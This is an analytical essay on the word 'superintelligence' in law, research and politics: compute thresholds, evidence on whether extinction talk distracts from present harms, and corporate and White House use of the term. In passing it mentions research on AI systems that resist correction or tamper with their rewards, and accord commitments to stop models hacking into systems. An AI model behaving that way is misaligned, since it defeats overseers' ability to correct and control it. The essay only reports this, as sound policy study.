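| OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Company policy | Yes | OpenAI gave it this rating on 1 September |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Company policy | No | The policy covers only Anthropic's models |
| "Covered frontier model" in the June order | In force, but voluntary | Unknown to the public | The benchmark is classified |
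| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations | In force | Almost certainly | OpenAI has not published the figure |
| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | In force | Probably | OpenAI has not published the figure; its revenue is far above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, 10²⁶ operations | In force from January 2027 | Probably | Same as California |
| AGI clause | Replaced by dates | No | OpenAI's payments no longer depend on AGI |
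| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 10²⁶ operations | In committee | Probably | Its definition of ASI does not affect the duty to take part in tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Unclear | It depends on the government's judgement |
| Sanders–Casar pause, 10²⁵ operations | In committee | Almost certainly | OpenAI has not published the figure |
| Sanders–Casar ban on precursors | In committee | Very probably | Astra's cyber rating suggests at least one of the six |
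| Sanders–Casar ban on ASI | In committee | Unclear | Nobody has fixed the domains, the people or the margin |

Uncertainty about computing power is easy to resolve, since OpenAI knows the figure and a regulator can demand it. More information would not settle whether Astra is an ASI under the Sanders–Casar bill, because people could agree on all its test scores and still disagree about which domains count. The same company could face no penalty or cease to exist, depending on how a judge read "most domains". The dispute would be even more confusing now that the US executive branch calls all AI "Super Intelligence".

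### Banning a system that nobody has built

A ban on building a superintelligence has to work before one exists. Nobody can test a system for superhuman ability until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to stop it. Inspectors therefore have to check earlier signs, such as the number of chips, the size of the planned training run or the abilities of the previous model. Even a law that names ASI would need such triggers to be enforceable.

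Lawmakers could leave the label out of those provisions. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. These limits would be far easier to enforce than a ban on "superintelligence", but they would also forbid harmless systems that need a lot of computing, and they might miss a dangerous system that runs efficiently.

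Lawmakers could instead ban the process that people expect to lead to superintelligence. Casar has called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that the present bill uses this term only once and never defines it. Lawmakers might base a definition on OpenAI's Critical level, a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, which auditors could at least try to measure. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The two measures use different baselines, but a doubling looks well short of a fivefold speed-up. It is unclear whether a doubling would count as "greatly" accelerating research under the Sanders–Casar bill.

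A fivefold threshold might be reached too late, however. If AI can speed up AI research that much, further advances could follow within weeks, before a regulator that needed several months of evidence had finished gathering it. A lower threshold would leave more time but would interfere with ordinary research tools. Choosing between them depends on how fast someone expects AI to improve, so the choice still relies on the forecast that the label "artificial superintelligence" stands for, even if the rule doesn't use the term.

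Regulators also need to know the purpose of a cap on computing, because they have to decide whether to lower it when training becomes more efficient. A stated purpose of preventing superintelligence would help, and the term would do little harm in a preamble, where no one's liberty depends on its exact meaning. But lawmakers could state the purpose without the label. In a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar asked Congress to ban AI systems "too powerful to control", which describes what he fears more closely than a comparison with human intelligence would. That standard would also let a developer keep a very intelligent system if it could show that people were able to stop it, provided that regulators had a reliable way to check.

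## Whether talk of superintelligence draws attention from present harms

Lawmakers can keep the label "artificial superintelligence" out of a statute, but people will still meet it in newspapers, lectures and parliamentary hearings. Critics think it does damage there because talk of existential risk lowers concern or resources for AI's present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. In June 2023, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called such talk a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve.

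The hypothesis combines three claims: that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, that it draws researchers and money away from them, and that it lowers their priority for governments. Any of these could be true without the others.

All three claims compare the real world with one in which people talked less about extinction, so a trend alone can't settle them. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about AI risks, 80 of them about present harms. After a wave of interest in superintelligence, they print 150, 90 of them about present harms. The number of articles about present harms has risen by 10, but their share has fallen from 80 to 60 percent. If the extra articles replaced stories unrelated to AI, the interest in superintelligence didn't reduce coverage of present harms. But if ChatGPT would have led editors to print 150 articles about AI risks anyway,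 with 80 percent of them about present harms, then it reduced that coverage by 30 articles.

### Public concern

Experiments test the claim about the public most directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

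In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

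The table gives the estimated effects of the existential headlines. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four results with P below 0.05. The adjusted P corrects for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
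|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
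| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so people had taken them in. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the effects in the last seven rows should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero after the correction.

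The exception is in Study 2, where people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P of 0.051 falls just short of the usual cut-off, and someone arguing that such threats distract from present harms could reasonably cite this result. But Study 3 tested the same effect and found a small rise. Its P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with a fall of up to 0.2 points but hard to reconcile with one of 0.42. Study 3 also measured the effect better, because each participant rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas participants in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points. The studies therefore can't exclude a slight effect on perceived impact, or one confined to Britons, who took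 part only in Study 2.

People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In Study 3, all the groups, including the one that had just read about existential threats, considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, which is strange if one of them is a catastrophe for humanity. This suggests that participants used the impact scale rather loosely.

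Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, so the results show little about people who have read such stories for years. The rating scale also let participants give every risk a high score, but someone who rates bias and extinction as equally serious might still write to a politician about only one of them. The control group read nothing, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction takes the place of another story. If the displaced story was about biased software, readers might never learn of the problem, even if the extinction story did not change their opinions.

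The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the label. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk people read about, and a headline can describe extinction through AI with or without the word "superintelligence". To test the word, researchers would have to give two groups the same warning and change only the term for the AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a design that would suit this test. Participants state their views on AI before and after reading a packet of news features and other material in which the researchers vary how human the systems sound.

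*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the opinions of 89 people before and after a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026, based on his and Yudkowsky's book. Soares also co-wrote the paper. An hour or more on superintelligence is a much stronger treatment than five headlines. But these people chose to attend, there was no control group, and the survey was about existential risk, so a change in their views would not show whether they had come to care less about other issues.

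Many experts nevertheless believe that the public is distracted. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and related fields in the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that popular stories present AI as either a cure for everything or a threat, which keeps people from understanding what the technology can currently do. They may be right about understanding, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. But experiments with thousands of people are better evidence about concern than the impressions of 25 experts, and the experiments count against the hypothesis, at least over the short term.

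### Research and funding

If talk of extinction had captured the attention of the people who build and study AI, their worries should reflect it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who had written AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024, a year after the extinction statement to which Richards and colleagues responded. The University College London team analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

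Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 percent. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 percent, followed by careless or improper use (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Bias had 4.5 percent and privacy 4.0.

The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It put "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI", which included superintelligence (2.0 percent), and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) in separate categories. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 10.4 percent, about the same share as malicious use, so nearly nine in ten researchers still named something else.

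O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. It is also evidence against a strong version of the distraction hypothesis, since most researchers still worried about other things after a year of prominent warnings. But researchers may not work on what worries them most. Someone who most fears misinformation may still take a job on the control of superhuman systems because those are the jobs available.

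The research project AI Impacts surveyed another 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. This survey seems to show far more alarm than the previous one, but the two are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about misinformation.

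Both samples may be skewed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation to take the survey, and she suspected that people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. Her concern about who replies also applies to the London survey, which had a response rate of 7.6 percent.

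In the London survey, about half the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1), but they were also more likely to name privacy (5 percent against 2). If expecting AGI drew attention from present harms, they should have been less likely to name privacy. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each person could name only one main worry. Only 2 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable named hype, against 10 percent of those who did not, so more of them were free to name something else.

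Published papers show more directly what researchers work on. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, that appeared by November 2023, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples that cause a classifier to fail. The few papers on existential risk were in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, along with work on machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards.

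In that literature, then, superintelligence had displaced hardly anything. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints, company reports and online forums such as LessWrong, and they point out that the forums are central to some parts of the field. Much of the work on superintelligence appears in those places. Their cut-off also came only months after the warnings of spring 2023, too soon for most of the research those warnings might have prompted to pass peer review.

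Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, covered a later period. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025 for words typical of AI safety, such as "loss of control", or of AI ethics, the field that studies bias, accountability and other present harms. They then used a language model to remove papers that didn't belong. Ethics terms were about as common as safety terms in the remaining 6,442 papers, of which 44.6 percent used only safety terms, 45.9 percent only ethics terms, and 9.5 percent both.

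The two camps rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller calculate that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. They also looked at pairs of authors from opposite camps and found that a chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of them, compared with an expected 21.5 percent if camp labels were randomly assigned in the same network.

The division looks milder in some of their other figures. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, which the paper treats as a sign of fragility. If camp labels were assigned at random, the figure would still be about 53 percent, so most of this concentration comes from the ordinary structure of scientific networks, in which a few people have far more connections than most. Of the authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had used terms from both fields.

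Two fields can both grow while their researchers ignore each other, so separation does not by itself show that one field distracts from the other. If researchers seldom move between the fields, the growth of one may take little away from the other. Any loss is more likely to be among students who could have chosen either field, and detecting it would require tracking students' choices or grant applications over time. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one source of tension between the camps but deliberately do not judge whether it is true. They also attribute the gap partly to engineers' difficulty in turning some recommendations from ethics research, such as calls for justice, into changes to a model.

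There is some evidence on funding, though it covers few organisations. The Ford Foundation is a major supporter of groups that work on present harms. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings about extinction, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, which added about $443,000 a year while the first grant was still running. The foundation's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

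These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but foundations often take months to decide, and nobody knows what they would have given if the public had never heard of superintelligence. They might have given less, because the warnings helped put AI in the news, and groups like these were an obvious choice for a foundation that wanted to respond to AI without endorsing talk of extinction.

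Whether spending on existential risk takes money from work on AI's present harms also depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Karnofsky has said that he would probably be helping people in poor countries if he didn't fear an AI takeover. This is one person's account, but it fits a group of donors who came to AI from charity work on global health. Their spending on superintelligence may take money from malaria nets rather than from research on face recognition. Direct competition is more likely in government research budgets, where one agency may have to divide a fixed sum between research on superintelligence and research on present harms.

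The claim that talk of superintelligence has diverted research and funding from present harms is therefore unproven, and the little evidence available leans against it. That evidence is much weaker than the experiments on public opinion, because nobody has measured a diversion or ruled one out.

### Policymakers' agendas

Governments are less able than the public to attend to several worries at once. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that talk of superintelligence could distract governments from present harms. At the time, leaders such as the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, were starting to mention superintelligence.

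O'Shaughnessy's main example was the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies that summer. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they required little for products already on sale. He also cited testimony to Congress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman proposed licences for future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today", and in O'Shaughnessy's account dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. A company has good reason to prefer this emphasis, because rules for systems it may never build don't add to its costs this year.

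He had two further worries. Belief in an imminent superintelligence might lead governments to accept costly policies they would otherwise reject, such as harsher restrictions on China's access to chips, or licences that small companies and open-source developers could not afford. It might also turn AI into a matter of national security, which would move decisions to bodies like the US National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat. That could harm people even if no official consciously ranked preventing extinction above reducing bias, because the people who knew most about bias would not take part in the decisions.

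Events over the next two months only partly supported him. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that putting hypothetical harms first would shift money and legislative attention away from existing ones. At the end of that month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous future models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and AI in elections. Introducing a bill is easy, but these bills show that politicians were still considering those subjects.

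The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, fits O'Shaughnessy's account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already dealing with such harms, which was a reasonable explanation for a summit on a global danger. But ministers who attended would have heard much more about losing control of AI than about present harms, such as a welfare office using it badly.

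The 2024 summit in Seoul added innovation and inclusion to safety. In Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. India organised the 2026 summit in New Delhi around "people, planet and progress". Over these summits, inclusion and the environment gained prominence while extinction lost it, as the distraction hypothesis would predict. But the hosts had also changed, and each had its own interests. The Paris meeting also shows that the wish to attract investment competes more strongly with present harms for attention than superintelligence does.

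Something similar happened to national institutions. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, ending its provisions on both bias and dangerous future models. The next month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or free speech. This is the clearest case of a government explicitly dropping a present harm from its agenda. But the institute kept fraud and child sexual abuse in its remit alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so it was prioritizing crime and security over everything else, and the change had more to do with security than with superintelligence.

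*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of the future affects what institutions do: what gets funded, what regulators attend to and whose expertise counts. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have created a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms. Roytburg and Miller see a similar gap in the first *International AI Safety Report*, which they say largely neglected bias. The 2026 edition does, however, count fraud and sexual deepfakes among established harms.

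The claim about agendas has the best support of the three. At some meetings and in some agreements, the focus on extinction left less time or scope for present harms. The evidence doesn't show that governments as a whole did less about those harms as a result, and the 2023 executive order is a substantial example of a government addressing both.

### Whether worries about AI reinforce one another

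The opposite view is that concern about one danger from AI makes people more receptive to others. A person who reads that AI might escape human control may also start to question its use in the local hospital. As this view predicts, existential headlines in Study 1 also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The rise in Study 3 was smaller and could be due to chance, so the evidence for this view is also weak.

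Google searches and Twitter followings give a little more support to the view that the warnings of spring 2023 did not draw attention from present harms. Searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics were higher after the warnings than before, and several critics of the claim that AI could cause extinction gained Twitter followers faster than they had been. Much of this would probably have happened anyway, because interest in AI of every kind was growing, but it is at least difficult to argue that the critics lost their audience.

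Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, no longer believes that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been wrong and had been saying so for over a year. He thought the distraction had not happened in policy either, because since Biden's order, people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, despite their reluctance to cooperate. His view deserves some weight because he gains nothing by admitting the mistake, but it is a judgement about politics, and O'Shaughnessy's examples show exceptions.

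Environmental politics offers a rough parallel. Over the past three decades, the share of deaths from air pollution fell in rich and middle-income countries while concern about the climate grew. This happened even though climate change gets far more attention at international meetings than air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of all deaths. Burning less coal helps with both problems, so campaigners on either one have reason to welcome the other's success. Some AI safety measures, such as outside evaluation and incident reporting, likewise help with both present harms and the risks of superintelligence.

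Linking AI safety to extinction could also hurt work on present harms without distracting anyone from it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that if people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, those who doubt the forecasts may resist safety measures in general, and researchers who work on ordinary failures may feel that the field is not for them. Some people who fear extinction complain, conversely, that arguments about bias made the word "safety" unwelcome to the Trump administration, which made it harder to raise concerns about loss of control. Neither effect has been measured well, but both are plausible, and both depend on which words people use.

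Concerns about superintelligence and present harms also stop reinforcing each other where their remedies conflict. Licensing only a handful of developers might reassure someone who fears superintelligence but alarm someone who fears the power of large companies. The two might help each other get a hearing before Congress and then oppose each other's bills.

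## How governments, companies and campaigners use the word

Campaigners use "superintelligence" for a machine they want governments to ban. Several companies use it for a product they hope to build, and since September 2026 the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" for all kinds of AI. Commentators have made confident claims about how these uses affect public opinion, investment and policy, but only a few of those claims are supported by evidence.

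### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction.

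The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

A distant target makes such a coalition easier to build. In March 2023 the same institute asked laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That would have delayed models that companies were about to build, and no leading company agreed to it. The 2025 statement doesn't cover present chatbots, so people who use one every day can sign it without giving anything up. But Bannon and Rice could both support the ban and still disagree about whether it covers next year's largest training run.

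Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. That would be a fair criticism of a draft law, but it is harsh for a petition, which can show lawmakers that people want a rule and leave them to write it. Writing it is hard, as the Sanders–Casar bill shows. The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague, since the statement doesn't specify what share of scientists would make a consensus or who would count them. But more than a third of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance, so scientists are not close to a consensus by any reasonable threshold.

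The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. About 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists had proved it safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines supporters of a delay and of a permanent ban, so it overstates support for either one. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

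In the same poll, 73 percent wanted robust regulation of advanced AI. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll about AI in general, which Hindustan Times cites, 71 percent preferred stricter guardrails. The questions and dates differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Americans need to think about superintelligence before they want rules.

### Two requests for a slower pace

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* ask companies to slow down the automated development of AI. Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

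Both requests can define what should slow down without using the label. An evaluator can ask how much of a company's research its models do, and how quickly new models improve, without deciding whether any of them is superintelligent. Someone who thinks ASI is impossible could still support a slower pace, because it is a problem at any level of ability if AI changes a company's models faster than staff can check the changes.

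The urgency is harder to explain without some idea of superintelligence, because slowing automated research would achieve much less if it were certain to level off at the ability of a good engineer. Amodei can express that concern without the word. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses "powerful AI" instead, which he defines partly as being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The *Statement on Superintelligence* depends more heavily on the idea, because it would prohibit superintelligence, but the description in its preamble could replace the word.

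### A product called superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Its only planned product was a safe superintelligence, and it intended to sell nothing before that. The company used the word in a sense close to the original, and its founders presented making superintelligence safe as part of the same engineering problem as building it.

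In June 2025, Meta began to gather its AI teams under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs. The next month, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that superintelligence was coming "sooner rather than later", though probably not for years. Meta defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Zuckerberg also promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals. This promise fits poorly with Meta's definition, because someone whose assistant surpassed them in every way could not easily tell whether its advice served their goals or Meta's.

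Microsoft set a lower standard for what counts as superintelligence. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, announced work on "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and mostly deal with particular problems. One of his examples was a system that diagnoses illness better than doctors do. A system that could do only that would be superhuman but narrow, like AlphaFold, and would not be an ASI. Microsoft could therefore keep its promise without building the kind of system that the *Statement on Superintelligence* would ban.

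The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) said superintelligence "means whatever the speaker wants". That is a slight exaggeration, because all three companies use the word to mean AI that is better than people. But they disagree about how much better, at what, and whether anyone should be able to buy it.

### Executive Order 14434

The US government's use of the word began with President Trump's objection to the term "artificial intelligence". Infostart's *Trump betiltja a mesterséges intelligencia elnevezést* (2026) reports that on 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal, and suggested "superintelligence" as one alternative. A week later he had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders and signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

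Section 1 explains the change by saying that the frontier systems of 2026 do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and that "Super Intelligence" better captures their promise and potential. It doesn't mention any danger or claim that a present model outperforms people at nearly everything.

Section 2 requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes keep Congress's wording, and agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts or presidential orders, so the June order on cyber abilities still has "Advanced AI" in its title. Federal documents will probably mix the old and new terms for years.

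Section 3 of the order defines "Super Intelligence", for now, as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. That includes a program that suggests films and the face-recognition software that led Detroit police to the wrong man. The order justifies the name by pointing to the most capable systems but applies it to every system that meets this definition.

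The same section gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities praised in section 1. The adviser must consider whether the new definition should change or replace the existing one for artificial intelligence, and draft matching amendments to other laws. Section 4 preserves agencies' existing powers, makes the order subject to available funds, and prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce it.

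The law firm Arnold & Porter concludes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes very little for most companies, because it amends no statutes, places no duties on private parties and carries no penalties. The firm sees the proposed definition as the part that could matter later. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law with a term that covered only frontier systems, a rule about AI in hiring might no longer apply to a simple program that sorts job applications, even though such programs can discriminate. A wider definition could instead bring in ordinary software.

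The 60 days ended on 28 November. By 4 December there was no public report that the adviser had delivered a proposal. He may still have met the deadline, since the order doesn't require him to publish the proposal.

### The president's claim about the SEC

On the day of that deadline, Trump announced a different plan. Angry that Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial" instead of using the new term, he wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, "will soon be making that term mandatory". Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* carries the post and an earlier one in which Trump wrote that the White House considered people "THE ENEMY" if they used "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the new term. In late October he had also promised to ban "AI" from all relevant documents and everywhere else.

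Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately explained what the agency would do. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, sets out the agency's options. The SEC has some authority to define terms and treat confusingly similar ones as misleading. Its staff could also issue guidance and question companies that kept writing "AI". A binding rule would probably need a formal process that included a study of the costs to companies. Companies could also challenge the rule as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

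A mandate might also create the kind of confusion the SEC exists to prevent. Meta has told investors that superintelligence is a goal some years away. If Meta had to use the same term for the software that already chooses its advertisements, a reader of its accounts could think the company had reached that goal.

### Who adopted the term

Some companies changed their vocabulary without a rule requiring it. The Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, writes that several US technology companies replaced "AI" with "SI" when they reported results in October, and attributes the change to pressure from Trump.

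| Company | Usage in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg told investors that the goal was to bring personalised SI to everyone |
| Tesla | Elon Musk used both terms when he discussed the company's humanoid robot |
| SpaceX | The quarterly report replaced "AI" with "SI" |
| Microsoft | The results kept "AI", but the letter to shareholders used "SI" eight times |
| Amazon and Alphabet | Both kept "AI" |

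Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* relays a similar account from CNBC, in which Zuckerberg and Musk adopted the new term on their earnings calls but the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet did not. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026), a Yahoo Finance post, instead reports that Microsoft dropped "AI" in its earnings release. The post is three short sentences long and doesn't quote the releases, so the more detailed account is more reliable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also took up the new term on social media, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*.

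Politicians have been slower to adopt the new term. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which only about one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used it after the order. Over several hours of panel discussions at the Federal Reserve, speakers said "AI" 141 times and the new terms 25 times, so the new terms made up about 15 percent of the combined uses.

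Government bodies have less choice about whether to use the word. The standards agency NIST announced that it was updating its language, and the Justice Department now has a Super Intelligence Task Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported another new body in October, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

### The White House accord

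Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. Its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the contents better. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments, under which each company must

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
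- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this work.

None of these commitments uses the word "superintelligence" or depends on whether a model is superintelligent. The companies' duties would be the same under a different title. The first commitment addresses the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face, and the others give more people inside and outside a company a chance to notice such a failure.

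The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no common testing method, and the government appoints no auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may not want to lose a valuable client.

In December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company meets these dates, but it could meet them all and still have poor controls.

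The accord may still gain some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns that regulators could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice or, if it was serious enough, as a misstatement to investors. The firm adds that customers could write the commitments into contracts, and that a court might come to regard them as ordinary care. No regulator or court has yet done any of this. The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

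### Whether the word alarms or reassures

Campaigners hope the word makes the danger easier to grasp. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objects to the government's new usage, arguing that "superintelligence" already refers to AI that is vastly superhuman and so extremely hard or impossible to control.

The White House seems to expect the opposite reaction. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new name as part of an effort to change the story about AI, whose image has suffered from fears about electricity prices and jobs. The Quinnipiac poll found that 73 percent of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community. Renaming AI "SI" gives people who worry about their electricity bills little reason to feel better about a data centre.

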